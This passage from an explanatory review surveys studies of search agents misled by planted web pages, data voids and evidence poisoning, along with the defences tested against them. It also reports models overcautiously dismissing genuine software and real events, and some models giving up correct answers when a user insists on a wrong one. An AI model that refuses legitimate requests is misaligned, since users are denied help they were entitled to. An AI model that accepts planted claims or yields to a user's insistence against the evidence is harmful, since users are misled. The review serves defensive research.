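In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) varied the position of false pages. Their SearchGEO test, published in June, used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they made up a brand and tried to get the model to recommend it. Each of 13 models answered every question once with genuine search results and six times with planted material among them, which makes 308 cases per model. The attack success rate covers the 264 cases with planted material.

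It ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini was nearly as resistant as Sonnet, at 0.8%, and the average was 13.4%. The kind of planted material mattered as much as the model:

| Planted material | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
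| A snippet that doesn't match its page | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| One source posing as an authority | 14.2% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 2.3% | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 2.3% | 29.5% | 65.9% |

Hidden instructions, a form of prompt injection, almost never worked. False corroboration was far more effective. In the last two rows, three of the ten search results were planted pages, compared with one in the other rows, so some of the difference could come simply from the larger number of planted pages.

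To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues ran further tests on Gemini 3 Flash. Showing the same institutional source two or three times made little difference. When the sources appeared to be different, the success rate rose from 39% with one to 55% with two and 77% with three. With three such sources, the rate was 77% when they were at the top or bottom of the results and 64% when they were in the middle, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar pattern in the experiment by Metales and colleagues, where varied wording was more effective than identical copies. The sources weren't independent in either case. All the planted pages promoting a brand served the same attacker, so a model that counted them as separate evidence was making the error in the odds example.

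Searching more did not guarantee resistance to planted material. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches per case and had an attack success rate of 9.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3 searches and GPT-5.4-mini 1.4. Sonnet flagged planted material as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. Chen and colleagues think the GPT models relied more on information from their training. Sonnet was also overcautious in a separate test, where it rejected genuine software.

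A failed attack could still influence an answer. When sources cited one another, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the brand still moved by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 (the reference answer) to 1 (the attacker's goal). Even Sonnet's answers moved this far in 8 of 264 cases. Sonnet's 0% rate also comes from a limited number of questions, so the true rate could be about 1%.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, judged whether the attacks had worked, and was also one of the models tested. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the pages, which changed GPT-5.4-mini's result in at most one case. A larger limitation of the rates is that every model received planted material in its first search, whereas an attacker outside the laboratory would first have to get the pages into the search results.

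### Instructions and scaffolds as protection

Chen and colleagues also tried two changes to the setup on three of the more vulnerable models. One was a defensive prompt that told the model to examine its sources, watch for hidden instructions, and require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The other was the standard version of OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, which is the software that surrounds a model and manages its instructions and tools. These are the attack success rates:

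| Model | Basic setup | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models, though Gemini still recommended the planted brand in about a quarter of cases. An attacker could get around a requirement for two or three independent sources by supplying three that look independent. The scaffold helped two models but made Gemini slightly worse overall and much worse against a single false authority, where the attack's success rate rose by 31.8 percentage points to about 59%. The researchers did not identify which part of the scaffold caused this. Developers can't assume that a setup that protects one model will protect another.

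### Why the two tests disagree

One false article eliminated most of GPT-5's correct answers, but three planted sources barely affected several models in SearchGEO. The two tasks gave models very different alternatives to the false material. The first used an invented world, which no model could know about in advance. SearchGEO asked about topics such as VPNs, supplements and investment funds, so a model could recommend a familiar brand without deciding whether to trust the planted pages. It also kept at least seven of the ten original search results.

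The tests also counted different errors. Shah and Ozgur counted every wrong answer, and GPT-5 was wrong 35% of the time even before they added the false article. Chen and colleagues counted only recommendations of the planted brand. The questions differed too. A factual question usually has one right answer, and the false article in the Synthetic Web supplied a wrong one to use instead. A request for a recommendation may have many acceptable answers, and the model would have to choose an unknown brand over all of them.

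SearchGEO also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the Synthetic Web tested GPT-5, o3 and older models. The two tests had no models in common, so the results can't separate progress in the models from differences in the tasks. Even newer models did badly in another study of product recommendations, which suggests that progress doesn't fully explain the difference in results.

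### When false support becomes more elaborate

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten agents that could search repeatedly and open pages before recommending a product. They describe a March 2026 television investigation that invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9, published fake reviews of it, and found that several chatbots recommended it.

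In their own test, published in September 2026, Bi and colleagues mixed planted pages with 72,039 genuine ones. The false claims and the number of planted pages stayed the same, but the presentation became more convincing in three steps. The pages first simply asserted the claim, then placed it in an ordinary-looking guide or review, and finally added apparent support such as ratings, certifications and user feedback. The table gives the share of cases in which an agent recommended the invented brand after encountering it. The second number in each cell is the result with a prompt that warned the agent to be cautious:

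| Agent | Bare claim | Claim in a guide or review | Claim with apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% / 17.2% | 38.6% / 19.6% | 51.6% / 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% / 33.3% | 47.6% / 49.2% | 46.8% / 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% / 10.9% | 32.3% / 24.2% | 35.9% / 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% / 35.5% | 59.3% / 42.6% | 69.4% / 60.3% |
| Average of all ten | 43% / 29% | 48% / 36% | 51% / 39% |

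These rates are much higher than those in SearchGEO, partly because Bi and colleagues counted weaker endorsements, such as calling a product "worth considering". They also left out cases in which the agent never saw the brand. Each rate is based on at most 120 questions, so small differences between agents could be due to chance. Some agents did not get steadily worse from one step to the next.

On average, however, the added support made the claims harder to reject. It had an even larger effect on whether agents recognized that the evidence was unreliable. Another model scored this recognition from 0 to 2, and without the cautious prompt the average fell from 1.02 for bare claims to 0.33 for claims with apparent support. Bi and colleagues call this the "corroboration trap".

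Few agents checked the claims independently. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that was not planted. Agents did this in about 2% of cases with the standard prompt and 17% with the cautious one. With the cautious prompt, agents checked equally often at all three steps but recommended the brand more often when it appeared to have more support.

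With the cautious prompt, most agents that accepted a false claim never checked it. Agents visibly accepted a claim and then checked it in only 23 cases, and they dropped the brand in 17 of those. That is too few cases for a reliable rate, but it suggests that the problem is too little checking. The researchers conclude instead that checking rarely leads an agent to correct itself after it has accepted a false claim.

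Bi and colleagues also found that Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B recommended fewer invented brands when they could search for themselves than when they received the top pages from a single search. Turning on step-by-step reasoning also reduced Qwen's rate of such recommendations from 50% to 34% with the standard prompt, and Kimi's from 48% to 38%. The cautious prompt, however, added an average of 1.8 searches or page openings per question, increased the text the agents processed by about a quarter, and made the answers slightly less useful.

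### Conflict that nobody planted

Search results also conflict when no attacker has tampered with them. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 254 factual questions whose search results were contradictory or contained no correct answer. The hardest 111, called SEAL-0, are those that several models, including GPT-4.1, failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts.

On SEAL-0, GPT-5 answered 15.3% of questions correctly without search and 43.2% with it, so searching helped even where the results were poor. The effect depended on how a model searched. DeepSeek-R1 could not run its own searches, and when Pham and colleagues put search results into its prompt, its accuracy on all 254 questions fell from 22.4% to 11.0%. The loss came mostly from questions about older facts, some of which it had answered correctly without the search results. These scores don't show how the models ordinarily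 perform, because the questions were chosen for their difficulty, and both models are now old.

Five researchers tried 50 of the questions. With unrestricted use of Google, they averaged 38.8% correct and the best scored 64.0%. When given one page with the right answer and four with conflicting or misleading information, they averaged 50.4% and the best scored 72.0%. The best model in this comparison, o3, scored 28.0%. The researchers did better than o3 but, unlike the people in the Synthetic Web test, still made many mistakes.

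Conflict between pages was only part of the difficulty. GPT-4.1 answered only 48.0% of questions correctly even when every page it received supported the right answer, because many questions also required counting, comparing dates or reading a chart. Models generally scored higher when the search results contained both right and wrong answers than when they contained no right answer. With search, o3 scored 34.7% when the results contained both and 30.0% when they contained no right answer.

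More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. The researchers report that o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% on SEAL-0 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. These scores correspond to 13, 19 and 16 correct answers out of 111, so the apparent drop from medium to high effort is three questions. This doesn't contradict the improvement Bi and colleagues found, since they compared reasoning with no reasoning and used later models on a different task.

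### When there is nothing true to compare with

In a data void, where searches return few reliable pages, a model may find no true account to set against a false one. Golebiewski and boyd described the problem for search engines in 2019 and identified five kinds. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created harmless examples of each:

| Kind of data void | Why reliable pages are scarce | Example from the study |
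|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Few accounts exist yet | Why small aircraft at an airshow were all red |
| New term | Someone has just invented it | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" |
| Outdated term | Reliable writers have stopped using it | "Heart balm actions", an old name for some lawsuits over emotional harm |
| Unusual name for a known idea | Reliable pages use the usual name | "Dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication |
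| Loaded question | Reliable pages don't address the premise | Whether governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside |

In this study, published in October 2026, researchers put one false page online for each of 56 data voids. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, which produced 504 answers.

The planted page appeared 31.0% of the time. None of the 15 pages on the least visible sites appeared, and the rate was 42.3% without them. Planted pages appeared most often for recent events and least often for loaded questions. All nine answers about one recent summit cited a page that described green jackets worn there as coordinated political branding.

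A page "appeared" in an answer if the answer cited it, used its content without a citation, or only listed its link among the sources. Most of these answers cited the page. An answer could count even if it told the user that the claim was doubtful. Guerra and colleagues looked for such warnings in the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, and found them in 40 (26.8%). The other 109 made up 21.6% of all answers, or 29.5% when the least visible sites are left out. These shares are a better guide to how often the false pages went unchallenged, though an answer without a warning did not necessarily repeat a page's false details.

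Asking skeptically did little to keep the planted page out of answers. The page appeared in 33.9% of answers to excited questions, 31.0% to neutral ones and 28.0% to skeptical ones, differences that could be due to chance. Skeptical questions did produce more warnings, which accompanied 41% of the planted pages that answers cited or used, compared with 16% for neutral questions. The study had no comparison group of well-covered subjects, so it can't show how much of the problem came from the lack of reliable pages. Its results are consistent with earlier research, which Guerra and colleagues cite, that connected chatbots' use of Kremlin-linked disinformation sites with gaps in reliable coverage.

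The absence of other reports can be evidence against a claim. If a claim about a large public event were true, there might be a 90% chance that another outlet would have reported it by now. The chance of finding no other report is then 10% if the claim is true and close to 100% if it is false, so finding none divides the odds that the claim is true by about ten. Even with a single page that triples the odds, the claim is less likely than it was before. But if the claim concerns a small company or an obscure legal term, there might be an 80% chance of finding no second report even if it is true. Finding none then lowers the odds by only about a fifth, so with the same page the claim is more likely than it was before.

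This reasoning could help a model doubt a strange story about a famous airshow, but it would help little with an unfamiliar term. A simple rule requiring a second source would have blocked all 56 planted pages, but it would also block every accurate page that is the only one on its subject.

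## Rejecting documents that are true

A model that ignored every document would never repeat a false one, but it would also learn nothing from the true ones. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) measured this loss in *Retrieved but Not Read* by giving models claims about facts that had recently changed, such as who runs a company. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, was right on 55.7% of the claims it gave a verdict on, little better than guessing. With its own web search, it was right on 97.5%.

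Rejection is therefore useful only if the model discriminates, which means rejecting false documents much more often than true ones.

### Where to set the threshold

However a model judges pages, it stops using a page that seems false beyond some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more false pages but also causes more false rejections, where the model dismisses a true page, while raising it causes more false acceptances, where the model uses a false one. The model can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling true pages from false ones.

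The best threshold depends on what each error costs. If p is the probability that a page is false, accepting it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false acceptance, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false rejection. The model should therefore:

reject if p > cost of false rejection / (cost of false rejection + cost of false acceptance)

If repeating a false page is four times as harmful as ignoring a true one, the model should reject any page with more than a 20% chance of being false. For a drug dose, the threshold might be much lower. It should be higher when the page is the only one with the answer, because wrongly rejecting it does the user more harm.

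A warning about misinformation can make a model more suspicious without making it more discriminating. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, described common persuasion strategies to two models, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. The models then rated how believable claims about recent events were, from 1 to 7, while answering as simulated US adults. These are Gemini 2.5 Flash's results for events it reported knowing nothing about:

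| Briefing | Average rating of true claims minus average rating of false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Persuasion strategies | 0.44 |
| Persuasion strategies, with a reminder that persuasive claims are not necessarily false | 1.96 |

Briefing Gemini on the strategies alone halved the gap between its ratings of true and false claims, because its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its rating of false claims did not fall. True claims also appeal to fear and cite authorities. When the briefing included the reminder, Gemini rated true claims higher and false ones lower than it had without a briefing.

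The other model, GPT-4o-mini, improved with the strategies alone. Its gap across all the claims grew from 0.77 to 1.61, and adding the reminder widened it to 2.06. But the model's chance of rating a random true claim above a random false one was about the same with either briefing (81% to 82%, compared with 68% without one).

The models in this experiment saw single claims with no supporting documents, so a warning might affect their use of search results differently. Still, Gemini's results show why researchers need to test warnings, such as those of Wan and colleagues, on true claims as well as false ones.

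### How many of the pages are false

Even a model that is good at telling true documents from false ones can be wrong about most of the documents it rejects, if most of those it retrieves are true. Suppose an assistant retrieves 1,000 documents, of which 20 are false. If it rejects 90% of the false documents (18) and 5% of the 980 true ones (49), only 18 of the 67 documents it rejects (27%) are false.

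The outcome is very different in a data void where half the documents are false:

| | 2% of documents false | 50% of documents false |
|---|---|---|
| False documents rejected | 18 of 20 | 450 of 500 |
| True documents rejected | 49 of 980 | 25 of 500 |
| Share of rejected documents that are false | 27% | 95% |
| Share of accepted documents that are false | 0.2% | 9.5% |

The model judges documents equally well in both columns, but when false documents are rare, even a small error rate on true documents produces more wrong rejections than there are false documents to catch. For half of its rejections in the first column to be right, the model would have to cut its false rejection rate from 5% to about 1.8%.

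Rejection can still be useful in an ordinary search. It reduces the number of accepted false documents from 20 to 2, and losing 49 true ones may do little harm if other pages contain the same information. A model needs stronger evidence to tell users that a document is false than to leave it out. Telling users that all 67 rejected documents are false would be much worse than omitting them, because 49 of those warnings would be wrong.

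In the data void, almost all the rejections are correct, but nearly one in ten accepted documents is false. The real figures would probably be worse, because a model in a data void has fewer reliable pages to compare a document with. The 25 true documents the model wrongly rejects may be the only accurate ones on their subject.

Many tests contain a far higher share of false material than ordinary search results do. Guo and colleagues, for example, used 240 false claims and 40 true ones. A developer who set the threshold for rejecting documents to minimize errors on such a test would make the model reject too many true documents in everyday use.

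### True pages that models don't read

A true page in the search results can't correct a model's answer if the model never opens it. Walters and colleagues studied 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, including football transfers, quarterly revenues, deaths and warnings on drug labels. They first tested Luna with its normal web search, then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same saved list of ten search results for each question. The list always included a page with the current answer.

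In August 2026, for example, the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, received 18 results and opened none. It answered yes and cited an article on PayPal's website. The article was out of date because Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its normal searches. With the saved results, the share ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Qwen3-8B. Models that relied on snippets gave outdated answers more often:

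| What the model did | Outdated answers |
|---|---|
| Answered from snippets alone | 6.4% (87 of 1,366) |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% (17 of 990) |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% (8 of 632) |

These figures combine different models and questions, so they don't show that opening a page prevents errors. Qwen3-8B relied on snippets the most and was also the least accurate model on open questions, which may explain part of the difference. Sports questions also produced far more outdated answers than average. When the open models answered them from snippets alone, 20.2% of the answers were outdated.

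A model can also give an outdated answer without rejecting a true document. For 70% of the sports facts, at least one snippet named the player's old club, and for 72% at least one named the new club. A model that answered with the old club might have relied on its memory instead of a current snippet, or it might have repeated an outdated snippet.

A more direct test used 50 claims that an athlete still played for a former club. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of these claims when it had to find the right page in the search results, and it opened no page for any of them. When the researchers put the same Wikipedia page in the prompt, it accepted none. The smaller gpt-oss-20b improved from 11 errors in 47 to 1 in 50. These two models mostly failed to read the evidence, and they rarely rejected it once they had read it. Qwen3-8B improved only from 16 errors in 49 to 8, and in those 8 cases it accepted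 the outdated claim despite having a true page in the prompt.

### What happens inside the model

Walters and colleagues examined the internal activity of these three open models to see how a model can read a page and still give the old answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each adjusting the output of the one before, and the last layer determines the next word. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which translates an earlier layer's output into words as if it came from the last layer and so shows which answer ranks highest at that point. A related method gave similar results.

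Each prompt listed facts about an athlete, including one that gave the old club as the current one, and asked which club the athlete played for. A second version added the athlete's current Wikipedia page. When Qwen3-8B answered correctly with the page, the new club moved above the old one in the upper layers and stayed there. When it answered wrongly, the new club ranked higher at first, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. The same reversal occurred in gpt-oss-20b. In Gemma's wrong answers, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

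The page changed the clubs' scores even when the model answered incorrectly, though less than when it answered correctly. In Qwen3-8B's correct answers, adding the page raised the new club's score by an average of 9.5 points and lowered the old club's by 7.4. In its wrong answers, the new club's score rose by 3.4 points and the old club's fell by 2.4.

The reversal doesn't establish why the models failed. The researchers grouped the runs by final answer, so the old club was almost bound to finish ahead in the wrong ones. Only the new club's earlier lead is informative, and it could have disappeared because of something the logit lens doesn't reveal. Walters and colleagues did not test whether the final layers cause the error, which would require changing the activity in those layers, perhaps by copying it from a successful run, and seeing whether the answer changed. Their prompts also stated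 the old club as a fact, so the page conflicted with another statement in the prompt as well as the model's memory. The analysis included only 13 wrong answers from Qwen3-8B and 9 from Gemma.

A simple change to the prompt corrected some errors in another task, in which models had to find the outdated line in a list of otherwise true facts. The researchers repeated the question after each page the model opened, so that the question was the last thing it read. Models then answered correctly in 41 of the 157 cases they had failed earlier (26%), although they might have answered a few of these correctly on a second attempt anyway.

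### Holding on to an earlier answer

A model may also ignore a true document because someone in the conversation has already given a wrong answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested this in November with four open models and difficult research questions. They first collected wrong answers that each model gave from memory, then asked the same questions again with up to 3,000 words of passages containing the right answer.

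This reverses the usual test of override rates, because the model started with a wrong answer and received true documents. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect override rate of zero on the usual test but fail this one completely.

In one condition, the conversation included the model's own wrong answer, worded as "The answer is" followed by the answer. In another, the user claimed to be certain of that wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

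| Model | Accuracy with passages alone | After its own confident answer | When the user insisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7% | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73.2% | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the models almost always corrected themselves when they had the evidence, but Nemotron often didn't. Of the 383 questions it had answered correctly with the passages alone, it returned to its own earlier error on 82 (21%) and to the user's wrong answer on 166 (43%).

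gpt-oss-120b lost answers in a different way. When the user insisted, it lost 67 answers that it had otherwise got right, abstaining in 34 cases and adopting the user's answer in only 19. In some of the abstentions, it may have been refusing to confirm a claim that the passages contradicted, which is reasonable but leaves the user without the right answer. The user's message differed from the model's earlier answer in speaker, wording and the request for confirmation, so the experiment can't show which difference had the largest effect.

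Pagadala and colleagues also let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for themselves on about 25 questions. Even when the researchers placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, the models opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage into the context raised accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with supplying a passage that didn't settle the question. But in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the passage from the start and still kept searching until it reached its limit, then gave no answer.

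In a separate comparison on 100 questions, the models found 8.6 percentage points more of the pages containing the answer when each search returned 20 results instead of five. Their accuracy hardly changed, apparently because they didn't read the better results.

### Real software and invented skills

Chen and colleagues found both kinds of error in a small addition to SearchGEO, their test of planted product recommendations. It concerned skills, which are add-ons that let an AI agent do a particular job, such as managing an inbox or running payroll. In ten scenarios, the researchers asked two models to recommend a skill for OpenClaw, a real agent system. Each model answered once with genuine search results and once with three planted pages that promoted an invented skill:

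| Search results | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Dismissed OpenClaw or its skills in 8 of 10 cases | Gave a sound answer in all 10 |
| With planted pages | Refused in all 10 | Gave the command to install the invented skill in all 10 |

Both models had resisted almost every attack in the main test. In this test, Claude resisted every attack but also gave no useful answer in any of the ten genuine cases, so its resistance is weak evidence of good judgment. GPT-5.4-mini's sound answers in the genuine cases are equally weak evidence, because it accepted every fake. An attack success rate would have shown only GPT-5.4-mini's problem.

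GPT-5.4-mini also made errors on agent systems other than OpenClaw. Across six scenarios for each of three systems, it accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. Claude accepted none, and its false rejections seemed specific to OpenClaw. It made no false rejections in three genuine cases involving another agent system, Hermes Agent, or in eight involving ordinary developer tools. The samples are very small, and even the 8 in 10 false rejections for OpenClaw are consistent with a true rate of only about half.

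Whether Claude dismissed OpenClaw also depended on what the skill would do. When Chen and colleagues changed four scenarios so that the skill only read information, for example by reporting flight prices instead of booking a flight, the dismissals stopped. A lower threshold for rejection makes sense when software will spend the user's money, because a false acceptance does more harm. But Claude could have declined to recommend a skill without denying that a real product was legitimate. It also gave no useful answer in three of the four read-only scenarios.

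### Denying real events

A false rejection is especially misleading when the assistant presents it as debunking misinformation. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that the magazine Wired asked chatbots about the United States' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Hours after the raid, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said Maduro had not been captured. Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation.

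These chatbots may never have retrieved a true report that they could reject. Two days later, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers conclude that the original problem was ChatGPT's inconsistency about when to search. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and may therefore have given it less computing power. In that case, the system treated a true premise as suspect before it had looked for evidence.

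An audit by the British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) found other cases in which assistants denied something true. Grok correctly told the auditors that Keir Starmer had not banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. When they asked again later, it claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact had published an article identifying the footage. Such cases were a small minority of the errors in the audit. In most of the errors, the assistant accepted something false.

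A model may also doubt true search results because it is confused about the date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro after a search for who led the US Department of War. The results were genuine, but they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, which the reasoning described as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". Gemini still named the right person, Pete Hegseth. The post reports that its answers were nearly always reasonable, so Gemini usually doubted true documents without rejecting them. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes an earlier test without internet access, in which the model accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery for saying that it was 2025. It accepted the date once it could search.

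A model that is wrong about the current date can reject a true page even if the rest of its reasoning is sound. Suppose a company has a 15% chance of replacing its chief executive in any given year. A model that knows its training ended two years ago should give a 28% chance that the name it learned is out of date. Suppose it then reads a page naming a successor, and that such a page is 40 times as likely to appear if there is a successor as if there isn't. The probability of a change rises to 94%. A model that thinks its training has only just ended might start at 1%, and the same page would raise the probability to only 29%, so it would reject the page.

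Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced this date confusion mainly to the example responses that Gemini learns from late in its training. The researchers took a version of Gemini 3 Flash from before this stage and trained it on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo, an open model. The resulting model doubted the dates of documents from 2026 when another Gemini model had written the example responses, but not when the responses came from Olmo's training set.

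Only a small share of the prompts mentioned dates, but using Gemini's responses for those prompts alone was enough to produce the confusion, and replacing only those responses with Olmo's prevented it. Deleting these examples had almost no effect, because the model still learned the behavior from Gemini's other responses. A developer who wants to stop a model from doubting true documents may therefore need to train it on examples of the right response, since removing the bad ones may not be enough.

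## Methods for making models reject false documents

A developer can remove false documents before the model reads them, change how the model reads them, or train it to judge them better. A user can also ask the model to recheck the evidence after it answers. Few studies report how many true documents these methods also remove or cause the model to reject.

### Filtering the search results

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter in which a separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, read the search results and removed any it rated unreliable. Each question came with one planted page among five genuine results. The 300 test cases covered five kinds of harm, including misinformation, advertising and prompt injection. The planted pages concerned events after the models' training, so the models could not easily check them against what they had learned.

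The filter caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages and roughly halved the attack success rate in two systems. Most of the pages it caught were easy to recognize, because Dong and colleagues had not tried to make them stealthy. The 44.2% figure doesn't show how many genuine pages the filter removed. In an ordinary search, where fewer than one in six pages are false, a larger share of the removed pages would be genuine.

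The researchers also added a reminder to the prompt that some websites might be unreliable, but it had little effect. GPT-4.1-mini could identify some of the bad pages when that was its only task, but it still used such pages when answering questions, even with the reminder. The more specific prompt in SearchGEO, which asked for two or three independent sources, worked better on some models.

The choice of model and search procedure made a larger difference than the reminder. These are the attack success rates for the misinformation cases:

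| Model | One search, using the user's exact question | Model decides when to search, up to three times | Deep research procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.7% | 90.6% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.9% | 81.1% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 76.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.9% | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 8.3% | Not tested |

The deep research procedure splits a question into several searches and reviews the findings before answering. It helped the three weaker models most, but GPT-5-mini did better when it controlled its own searches. Some of that advantage may come from cases where the model never searched and so never received the planted page. The GPT-5 models scored above 97 out of 100 for helpfulness in all these conditions, so their low rates did not come from refusing to answer.

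These rates probably overstate the danger of a typical false page, because Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if the planted page had already misled a system built on Qwen3-8B.

### Using ratings and curated collections

Instead of judging each page, a developer can rely on ratings of its source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability rating for its type of source:

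score = similarity × reliability

If a page's score is its similarity multiplied by its reliability, a page with a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 would score 0.45 and rank below a page with a similarity of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9, which would score 0.54. On a collection of 120 health documents, this scoring method raised the share of suitable documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. The test assumed that labels on the documents identified the unreliable sources. The method would also raise the rank of false pages on highly rated sites and lower that of true pages on poorly rated sites.

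NewsGuard, a company that rates news publishers and licenses its data to technology companies, tested that data as a guardrail. According to its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), analysts used ratings of 35,000 publishers to keep unreliable sites out of the answers, and a database of known false claims to supply a prewritten debunk whenever a question or an answer matched one.

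NewsGuard's analysts wrote 30 prompts about false claims from Russian influence operations. Ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 20% of the time, while the system with the guardrail repeated none. NewsGuard was testing a product it sells on the kind of claim it already tracks, and the system had access to the debunks, so the result doesn't show how the guardrail would handle a claim that no one has yet added to the list. The company compared its system with other chatbots, not with the same model without the guardrail. It reports no test on true claims that resemble the false ones, so the false rejection rate is unknown.

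A developer can go further and let the model read only a collection that experts have prepared. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, using more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Fifteen models had to predict PolitiFact's rating of each claim, one of six from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarizes the results using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights the six ratings equally.

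Answering from memory, the models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if the ratings were equally common. Reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search moderately helped OpenAI's models, which often cited PolitiFact itself, but Google's models had trouble finding useful pages. When given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best system scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without them.

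The summaries came from the same articles that explained the ratings, so the models were nearly given the answers. The result shows that a model can use a good fact-check when it has one, but not that it would reject a false document, because the collection consisted of PolitiFact's own work. In RAGuard, which also used PolitiFact's rulings, passages from Reddit made models less accurate. Curation keeps out such passages, but it also excludes every true page outside the collection, and it can't help with a claim that no fact-checker has examined.

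### Answering from each document separately

Unlike a filter, a voting method can limit a false passage's influence without detecting that the passage is false. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a false passage can change only one of the answers being combined.

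Suppose the model has k passages for a multiple-choice question and an attacker controls k′ of them. Each passage gives one vote. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the answer that leads among the genuine passages is certain to win if:

votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > k′

Suppose one of ten passages is planted. If six of the nine genuine passages support the right answer, two support a wrong one and one gives no answer, the right answer leads by four votes, and the attacker can only reduce that lead to three. With three planted passages, the right answer still wins by five votes to four if five of the seven genuine passages support it and one supports the attacker's answer. With five planted passages, the attacker can force a tie even if all five genuine passages agree.

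In general, the lead can't be larger than k − k′, the number of genuine passages. The guarantee therefore requires k − k′ > k′, so fewer than half the passages can be planted. If many of the genuine passages are irrelevant or wrong, the guarantee fails well before half are planted.

Open questions are harder because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and passes only the common ones to the model for a final reply. In the default settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers or in three, whichever is fewer. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in two answers, so a single planted page can't get "Fuji" passed to the model. A single planted page is enough if only five passages produce an answer,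 because the keyword then has to appear in just one.

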